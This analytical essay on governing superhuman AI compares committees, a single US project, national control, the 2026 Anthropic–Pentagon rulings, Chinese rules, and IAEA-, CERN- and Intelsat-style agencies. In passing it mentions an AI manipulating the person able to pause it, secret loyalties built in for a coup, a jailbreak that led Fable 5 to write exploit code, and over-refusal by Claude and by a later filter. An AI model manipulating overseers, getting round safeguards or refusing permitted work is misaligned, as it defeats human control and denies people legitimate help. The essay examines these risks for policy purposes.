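The 0.12% figure holds only if the five members make mistakes independently. Suppose they all consult the same adviser, who misleads all of them 4% of the time. The rest of the time, each has an independent chance of about 1% of being wrong, so each member still errs 5% of the time. The chance of at least three wrong votes is then about 4%, more than thirty times as high as before and almost as high as the 5% for a single holder. For five rivals with the same adviser, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 23% to about 9%, because their mistakes tend to coincide. The committee is still safer than the rivals, but by a factor of about two instead of nearly two hundred.

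A superhuman AI could easily be that adviser. If five officials ask the same model whether it is safe to release, their opinions are not independent. Even models from different developers may miss some of the same problems if their training was similar.

Capture weakens the protection of requiring several votes even more, because it is deliberate. If a president can dismiss three of the five members at will, the president effectively controls the majority. Someone who wants a release can target whatever the members have in common, such as the minister who appoints them or the computer system that records their votes, rather than wait for three members to make a mistake at the same time.

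### Forethought's case against a single project

The same trade-off appears in a debate about whether the United States should merge its frontier AI projects or close all but the leading one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this in a rough note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain and says nobody should be confident of the opposite either.

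A single project would end racing between American companies. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks, since teams inside one project can race too, regulation could restrain separate companies, and competitors have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems. A single project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all the computing power might give the United States a bigger lead, which would let it slow down when AI becomes dangerous without falling behind. But China might centralise in response, or try to hold the project back by blockading Taiwan. Pausing a project founded to beat China would also be politically hard, however far ahead it was.

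It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best people. But it would be a much more attractive target, so serious attacks might come earlier. It could also be very large. A defender of the note imagined three laboratories with 100 employees each being replaced by a single project with 1,000, any of whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

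Forethought thinks a single project would clearly increase the risk of concentrated power. With no rivals, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secret loyalties built into its AI systems to prepare a coup. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker relative to it. It would also be closer to the president, who can pay more attention to one project than to five. Designers could give it checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop it from ignoring them once it became powerful enough.

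That question still has no good answer. Some of the note's other premises look weaker than they did in 2024. Forethought thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between American companies, yet two years later federal vetting is still voluntary. But OpenAI's pause in September 2026 suggests that stopping is possible even during a race.

Other writers also worry about concentrated power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) objects to measures that would reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a favoured few, and prefers restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against concentrating power, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate high safety standards.

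Forethought doubts that centralisation is inevitable, so whether to centralise is still worth arguing about. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if total revenue is more than double the cost of training, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A leader whose AI improves itself might still pull far ahead, so Forethought suggests requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit concentration, but it would also give more organisations weights that they might leak or misuse.

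Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what follows if a single project wins anyway and grows into something like a world government. It tentatively concludes that, in that case, a coalition of democratic governments should lead the first project under an explicitly temporary arrangement.

### The replies in favour of centralisation

Readers challenged the note in the comments on its forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project*. One compared building an AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems, so more projects mean more draws. If a single misaligned system could destroy or disempower humanity, having drawn an aligned one three months earlier might not help much. This risk differs from the unilateralist's curse because it comes from repeating the same gamble, and it exists even if the projects agree completely about what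 is worth doing.

A defender of the note replied that one responsible project might rescue everyone, for instance by finding a way to align AI and sharing it. The two sides make different assumptions about attack and defence. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each project independently has a 40% chance of building its AI safely. If one success is enough to protect everyone, five projects achieve this 92% of the time and one project 40% of the time. If one failure is enough to ruin everyone, five projects avoid this only 1% of the time. The defender thought that more projects help now and for the next few years, but conceded that this "could easily reverse" in the case this report considers, when AI is superhuman and can design weapons capable of ending the world.

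On security, the critics said that several projects are only as safe as the weakest. One supposed that a thief would have a 50% chance against a single project, or 33% against each of three because the effort would be divided. The thief would then succeed against at least one about 70% of the time (1 − 0.67³). On these assumptions, three projects would be safer only if the chance against each fell below about 21%. A defender of having several projects replied that each need only be secure enough, and expected the US government to be able to bring two to five projects up to the fourth level of a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND, and perhaps to the fifth. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had yet reached even the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

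Another commenter predicted that centralisation would slow AI progress massively, which could leave more time for safety research. The commenter cited fusion power, arguing that government money went to one type of reactor for about half a century and crowded out the alternatives. Others blamed fusion's slow progress on difficult physics and the lack of good enough materials. The Manhattan Project isn't evidence either way, because hardly anyone in the West was working on an atomic bomb before it. A government that centralised AI to win a race would presumably try hard to move quickly.

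Belfield would move the largest training runs into a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He thinks this could be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than projects led by technology companies or by single states. A purely American project looks less attractive. Barnett and Scher judge that, compared with lightly regulated private competition, it would lower the risk of misuse by outsiders from high to low but raise the risk of war from medium to high.

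One participant who had defended several projects later became more worried about racing, but still thought two were probably better than either one or six. This seems sensible, because the first rival ends the monopoly and each further one adds risk. If each holder has a 5% chance of a wrongful release, as assumed earlier, the overall chance is about 10% with two holders and 26% with six. Forethought thinks the number of projects matters less than their quality, and that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project is larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

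### Rivals and vetoes

Dividing power among rival controllers guards against different dangers than dividing it among members of a single controller who hold vetoes. Rival controllers each have their own model weights and computers, and can act without anyone else's consent. A member with a veto can block an action but cannot take one alone.

Vetoes protect well against a careless actor, as the 0.12% figure shows, but less well against capture. Forethought observes that checks inside a single project are easier to abandon than checks between competitors, because internal checks are a matter of policy, while competitors check one another to survive. A leader who controls the only superhuman AI can ignore a vote or replace the voters, but would find it much harder to ignore a rival with a comparable AI.

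Several rival controllers protect against capture better than one does, but only if one captured rival cannot overpower the rest. If each of five rivals has an independent 5% chance of being captured, the chance that all five are captured is about one in three million, but the chance that at least one is captured is 23%. The second figure matters more the further ahead the captured rival is. Rivals are also not always independent, since they may buy chips from the same supplier or answer to the same president.

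Several companies could develop AI under some central control. Forethought counts development as centralised only if a single project does the initial training of the most capable models. Under that definition, development could stay decentralised even if competing companies needed a central body's approval for any large step up in capability. One critic replied that regulation this close would amount to centralisation anyway, so the disagreement is partly about what "centralisation" means. The companies could all build AI, but none could do the most dangerous training runs without the central body's consent. A faction that captured that body could favour one company by refusing all the others, but it would have no superhuman AI of its own.

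## Control by a national government

A central body that approves or refuses the most dangerous training runs would most likely belong to a national government, which already has inspectors, courts and police. The government might only have the power to refuse training runs, or it might take over the companies that develop the AI.

### A ladder of national control

The mildest form of national control is supervision and licensing. Developers stay private, but officials examine their models and can refuse permission to train or release one. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) describes with some disgust a draft bill that Anthropic is promoting. The bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

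In a public-private partnership, the state supplies money, secure buildings or secret data and gets a say in return. Such partnerships can be very close. For example, the US government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories, but contractors run them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission mainly wanted long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would make the programme a partnership, although its name suggests nationalisation.

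A government can also buy shares in AI companies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer cites reports that senior Trump officials have held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring stakes or sharing profits. How much control a stake gives depends on its voting rights. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed not to have a board seat.

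Nationalisation is the strongest form of national control, because the state then owns and runs the developer. A government might gain most of the same control without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US president direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. If a government project took all the computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

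| Form | Decision rights that move to the state | Who decides the cases nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and licensing | Inspect; a veto over building, release or continued use | The developer, unless officials may add conditions to the licence |
| Public-private partnership | Access for the state's own purposes, and whatever else the contract grants | Usually whoever owns the weights and the computers |
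| State shareholding | Part of the gains; other rights only with enough votes | The board, which the state may or may not control |
| Nationalisation | All six | The state |

The rows are ordered from least to most government ownership, which only roughly matches the order from least to most control. For example, a regulator that can stop any training run has more control over superhuman AI than a government that owns a tenth of a developer's shares but appoints no director.

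### The case for national control

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of force in a territory. A company whose AI could defeat the police and the army would end that monopoly, so no government could safely leave such an AI in private hands. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, made a democratic version of this argument in a February 2026 post, writing that the president and the American people, rather than "unelected tech executives", should determine what the armed forces do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reproduces the post.

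This is a strong argument for giving the state command of any military AI and the power to stop any other AI that threatens it, but a much weaker one for letting the state decide what an AI does in hospitals or schools.

A second argument for national control is that it would help protect model weights from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to keep their weights from a determined foreign state without government help. That seems right, but a government can help protect the weights without owning them, so the argument supports only a partnership between government and companies.

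The argument for government ownership of AI, rather than control alone, compares AI with weapons of mass destruction. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that the most powerful systems may soon be more like weaponizable nuclear material than like cars or aircraft. No company is allowed to build, own or sell nuclear weapons, so Daalder concludes that if Amodei is right, the state should both own and control AI. Ackerman likewise calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with.

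The comparison only partly supports Daalder's argument. A nuclear warhead has almost no peaceful use, but a superhuman AI would have thousands, so it is more like nuclear technology as a whole, which includes power stations that American companies own under federal licence. One of Daalder's readers also objected that nuclear control relied on restricting fissile material, and that AI has no similar chokepoint because people can copy a model. This overlooks chips and data centres, which are scarce and hard to hide for now, but it is a fair objection to any plan that begins after a model's weights have leaked.

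Which state becomes the owner also matters. Daalder suggests that Anthropic sell itself to the European Union because the EU takes regulation seriously, though he admits the idea sounds outlandish. The US government would almost certainly block the sale.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined several of these arguments in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running what he called The Project by 2027 or 2028. Under it, the leading laboratories and cloud companies would work for the state much like defence contractors, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought no start-up could be trusted with superhuman AI, and that an official chain of command was safer than a chief executive's judgement.

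Barnett and Scher used this as one model for their scenario of an American national project, and they list what the project would have to achieve. The United States would need to stay ahead of other countries, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any hardware or software limits, avoid building a misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If it had an independent 90% chance of achieving each of these seven goals, a number invented for illustration, it would have only a 48% chance of achieving them all. Private developers face some of the same difficulties, especially misalignment, so the 48% figure is not a reason to prefer them. But the national project would also add a goal of its own, which is to gain a decisive advantage over every other country.

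### Seven safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a US government AI project less dangerous if it happens, after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development.

The people who work directly with a model will notice trouble first, so they need a fast way to tell those in charge. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, each time effective computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a set list. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought a decision was unsafe could take it to a panel anonymously,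 through a representative, and the panel would have to resolve the dispute rather than just note it.

**Pause protocols.** Any technician could halt a training run at once by contacting one designated person. The project would keep that person away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Similarly, anyone on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord to stop the line. This power would produce false alarms. If each of 500 staff had a 0.1% chance of stopping the run by mistake in a given month, there would be at least one needless stop in about 39% of months. Hour-long stops are worth accepting to catch a real emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse worries more about saboteurs, which is partly why she wants senior approval for longer pauses.

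The president could also order a halt. But to continue past a checkpoint, such as the start of training or the first use of a model inside the project, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. American nuclear regulators want a reactor design to show less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years, or about a 0.1% chance per decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher quoted by Ackerman, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is about a hundred times the regulators' limit for a meltdown, a far less harmful accident.

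**Board oversight.** A civilian-led board of technical experts would judge the safety cases. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or refuse key decisions. The board would decide by a simple majority if the project could reverse the decision, and by a supermajority if it could not.

**Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors would check how the project manages risk. A separate team with no role in managing risk would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

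A **geopolitics division** would track rival countries' AI progress and plan for crises such as a threat of military action, the theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

**A verification project.** Engineers would develop ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into the chips.

Under a plan for automated research, the board would limit how much authority AI systems could have in AI research, with closer supervision as they sped up the research.

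The second and third features matter most. Either the president or a junior engineer can stop the project, but neither can push it past a checkpoint alone. This nearly meets the coup argument's requirement that nobody can command the AI without the agreement of people who can refuse. This safeguard depends entirely on board members keeping their jobs after they refuse, because a president who could dismiss them would have the votes within a week.

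The design is weaker on what happens after the AI works. It leaves contingency plans for an internal power grab to the geopolitics division, which would be part of the same project as the people grabbing power. Hastings-Woodhouse does ask the leadership to decide early how it would use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, provoking retaliation or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She says this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

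### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to take the right to set aims away from a developer it did not own. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

The Department of War had used versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibition was purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not reliably run autonomous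 weapons, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

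Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a firm that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

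Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures in March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes and said the dispute over safe military uses was not for her to settle. But she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of the three measures. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and were left arguing that the department could not trust a company that had been hostile in the press.

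Anthropic lost a second case. The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the department's use of one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in the appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority said that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though other federal agencies may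 still buy it.

The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The statute Lin considered requires a bad motive, and she did not find one. The appeals court held that the other statute requires only a reasonable fear that the product will fail. The court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but gave it little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had fixed the problem.

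Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

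The state's power was large but limited in kind. It could refuse to buy Claude and make others in defence work refuse too. It never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model, so nobody knows whether the courts would have allowed that. It didn't need to, because a developer's refusal is a weak check on the state if a competitor will agree. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, OpenAI signed a contract allowing "all lawful purposes", with human control of weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires it.

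The appeals ruling poses a problem for anyone who accepts the coup argument, which calls for AI that refuses some orders. If the ruling stands, a department can exclude a supplier because it reasonably fears that the supplier's model will refuse orders. The judges had in mind tasks that the contract permits, and soldiers in combat do need equipment that works. But the department would judge which refusals are reasonable.

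### The export-control order of June 2026

The second test concerned the rights to grant access and to stop. The directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect as soon as Anthropic received it, on the afternoon of 12 June. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched the models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

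*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, its own and other companies', and reports that they could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but outsiders could check it.

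Officials approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on the 30th. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests during routine coding. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing work. According to DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), using the engineers' term to mean agreement with his government.

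The order was a poor fit for the problem. It restricted access by nationality because export law works that way, but an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The government had also taken part in testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so officials had already had a chance to examine the model they were withdrawing.

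Even so, the order worked as a kind of licence. Federal vetting was still voluntary, but after 18 days offline Anthropic had accepted closer inspection than the law required of any company, and other developers will have noticed. When it received the directive, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, having just lost its best product. The standard is still reasonable, because an official who can switch off a model without explaining why could do so for bad reasons.

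### How China supervises its developers

Most of China's leading AI developers are not state-owned, but they work under much closer supervision than American ones. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent its model from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials may inspect a provider, which must then explain its training data and how its algorithm works.

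A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical requirements for these duties. A developer must have at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops developers from passing the test with a model that avoids politics altogether.

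The Chinese state therefore has a large part of the rights to set aims, grant access and inspect, but less of the right to build. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company can train a very powerful model for its own use without going through this process. That is a serious gap if, as Hastings-Woodhouse argues, the worst dangers can appear during training or internal use. A 2024 national framework mentions AI that might try to seize control from people, but it is non-binding guidance.

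Matt Sheehan, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), traces China's early AI rules largely to the Communist Party's wish to control information. He notes that the filing system gives officials tools and experience they can reuse for other purposes. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the rules protect the public very little and mainly signal support for the industry. She warns that this leniency could lead to accidents.

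The Chinese state can also do more than the written rules set out. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which gave it the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The state can evidently intervene in any matter it considers important enough, so it effectively holds residual control. A Chinese developer in Anthropic's position in February 2026 could hardly have expected a court to rule that the government had punished it for criticism.

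### Objections and replies

Thierer objects both to "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and to "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He argues that in a market, companies find out which ideas work by trying them and sometimes failing, whereas officials who co-own AI companies must decide in advance which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather rely on broad taxes and general regulation. For most AI he is probably right. But trial and error works well only when people survive the errors, and slower progress on a system nobody can control would be no loss. A government could take over the few most dangerous training runs and leave everything built on weaker models to the market, though it would have to resist the temptation to keep extending its control.

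He also sees a danger to speech, and the Pentagon case supports him. Anthropic won in California because a private company has First Amendment rights it can enforce against the government. A nationalised developer would have no such rights against its owner, so ministers could decide what its model tells hundreds of millions of people about the ministers themselves. Congress could put the state's AI under an independent body, as some countries do with public broadcasters. But those broadcasters are most independent where governments have long respected their independence. A new AI body would lack that history and control a far more valuable asset, so its independence might be less secure.

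Civil libertarians fear surveillance. Reason quotes Edward Snowden, who disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, as saying that developers should build systems in which there is never "a head that the state can point a gun at". A party in office could use a state-owned AI to find its opponents' donors, predict its opponents' plans and answer their arguments in advance. Defenders of national control can point out that private ownership hasn't prevented this, given the contract that OpenAI signed. Reason argues that neither companies nor governments deserve trust, and that developers should train respect for liberty into the models. But under nationalisation, the government would control the training meant to restrain it. Giving opposition parties and courts access to the same systems would help more, though a majority could vote to withdraw that access.

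Foreign governments would have good reason to fear an American national project. Barnett and Scher list an arms race and the breaking of international norms among its main drawbacks. The June directive made no exception for allies, so a British hospital lost Fable 5, as a Chinese one would have. However, China already has to assume that Washington could take over a private American AI in a crisis. A government can also sign a treaty and admit inspectors on behalf of a project it owns. That helps only if the government wants a treaty, and it probably doesn't if it founded the project to gain a decisive advantage.

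The last objection is that the best researchers would leave. Many are foreign, and the June directive showed how quickly a security rule can shut foreign staff out of their own work. Others object to military uses. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let it lapse. People usually reply that the Manhattan Project recruited many refugees from Europe, but it did so during a world war, when its scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. A government could keep some researchers by hiring through contractors at market salaries and by granting foreign staff security clearance early. These measures would keep fewer of those who object on principle, who are also the people most likely to blow the whistle.

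### How a national government does on the seven tests

An elected government has more legitimacy than any company, at least among its own citizens. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic agreed that the department is entitled to choose its own tools. But people in other countries cannot vote in American elections, so the American government has no better claim than a company to decide for them.

Accountability is mixed. Anthropic got a temporary ruling within four weeks of the February measures and a final one in six months, and the case forced officials to give their reasons. The June order lasted 18 days and ended without a public explanation of its technical basis. Courts can hold a government to account when it acts against someone with the money and standing to sue, but nationalising an AI company would remove the most likely plaintiff.

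Government competence is poor at present. In June, officials acted on a private company's research into an ability that rival models already had, if Anthropic's tests are right. A government can correct this by hiring experts and getting early access to models, and licensing would be enough to justify both.

The executive's great strength is speed. Within hours of sending a letter, the executive had cut off users around the world from a model. If that was a mistake, it was slower to correct it. Speed also helps in an emergency only if officials have correctly identified it as one.

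National control is the most vulnerable to capture. The president is the person best placed to capture the controller, because he or she already runs it, commands the army, appoints the officials and can punish critics. A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could resist a president as long as its members were safe from dismissal. Licensing is less vulnerable because a captured regulator would have no superhuman AI to use.

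Governments know how to share the gains from AI through taxes and public services, and they can do so without owning stakes in AI companies. Whether they would share the gains fairly at home depends on who wins elections, and almost no government shares much with foreigners.

The more control a government takes over AI, the harder that control is to reverse. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, a contract runs out, and a government can sell its shares. Voters could in principle reverse a nationalisation too, but only while the government still depended on them. It might no longer depend on them after a few years of using an AI it owned to run the police, the army and the tax office.

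## Control by a multinational agency

A government that controlled a superhuman AI would make decisions for billions of people who cannot vote in its elections. A multinational agency, created by treaty between states and with its own powers over AI, would give at least some of those people a representative. Its supporters usually compare it with three organisations, overlooking how much their jobs differ. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants that belong to others, the physics laboratory CERN builds and runs its own machines, and the satellite organisation Intelsat was a business whose members had votes in proportion to their investment.

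### An inspectorate

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, proposed an international authority over every project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. It would deal only with threats to human existence and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then make it law, but American developers were still at the voluntary stage three years later.

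Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies kept to them, and help members to use AI. That help would give states a reason to let inspectors in, as the IAEA's promotion of nuclear energy does. By his count, 178 of the 193 members of the United Nations belonged to the IAEA in 2024. Under his proposal, only countries that the agency had certified could get the most advanced chips. The agency could start small, as the IAEA did when its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. National AI institutes would first test models and compare methods, governments would then turn the best methods into standards, and inspectors would enter data centres only after that.

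An inspectorate would have the right to inspect and perhaps part of the right to stop. Whoever owned the weights and the computers would keep residual control.

A multinational agency's enforcement would also be weak if it copied the IAEA's. When a state breaks its commitments, the IAEA's board can cut off technical help and report the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so if an AI agency relied on the Council for enforcement, each country could veto penalties against itself.

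### A joint laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay according to national income, but each has one vote. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A laboratory for superhuman AI could also forbid military work, but it would lose control of its model weights if it published them.

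The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European version. EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would control it, and others could join later in a lower tier without access to sensitive technology. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a legal form the EU already uses for research partnerships, and would cost at least €30 billion to set up. The think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, proposes putting the researchers in a single hub and the computers in one to five others, and sharing the benefits among participating governments and businesses.

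Such a laboratory would make Europe less dependent on American companies, but nothing in its design would stop those companies from continuing their own work. If the laboratory succeeded, it would add another competitor.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a joint laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would remove competitors by banning such work everywhere else. They did not try to show that governments would agree to the ban or how governments would enforce it. Both would be harder than founding a laboratory, which governments already know how to do. MAGIC would also hold nearly all the decision rights, so it would need strong internal checks against the errors and capture that threaten any single controller.

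### A consortium

Intelsat began as an American Cold War project. In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union in space, and his officials feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a satellite monopoly serving only rich countries. Although the United States could have gone ahead alone, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations, and in 1964 the United States and a small group of allies agreed to own the satellites jointly. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) treats this history as evidence that a country with a commanding lead may still choose to share control if it gains enough from it.

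In 1964 the allies' committee made policy, COMSAT managed the satellite system, and other companies built the equipment. A consortium for superhuman AI could similarly hire an existing developer.

| | Inspectorate (IAEA) | Joint laboratory (CERN) | Consortium (Intelsat, 1964) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all states | European states, with partners elsewhere | The United States and its allies at first, then open to others |
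| Voting rule | One vote per state on a 35-member board | One vote per state | Votes in proportion to investment, with extra support needed for important decisions |
| Powers | Sets standards, inspects and reports | Builds and runs its own machines | Owns the satellites and decides who may connect to them |
| Funding | Contributions from member states | Contributions based on national income | Investment by members, who share the revenue |
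| Enforcement | Withdraws help and reports to the Security Council | Can expel a member, but has no power over other laboratories | Refuses connection to unapproved ground stations and suspends members that do not pay |

### Votes that follow money

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) prints the Intelsat treaty with each founder's quota. The quota set a member's share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators estimated the cost at $200 million. The United States had a quota of 61%, so it would pay $122 million. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Japan 2%. The Vatican had 0.05%, or $100,000.

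Later members could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The United States would start with 61%, so it would always keep at least 50.6% (61% × 0.83). MacAskill and Hadshar give its opening share as 60.1%, but a share of that size could fall to 49.9%, which would contradict the guaranteed majority they describe.

The United States held 61% of the votes, so on ordinary matters it could outvote all the other members combined, and they could pass nothing without it. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets and large contracts, required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% in all. The United States and Britain together had 69.4%. Adding Canada's 3.75% left them just short, but adding France's share was enough. The European members could block a listed decision by voting together, because Canada,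 Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them. But if a dispute over a budget, a contract or a launch lasted 60 days, the required margin fell to exactly 8.5 points, and the United States could go ahead with the support of only those three countries.

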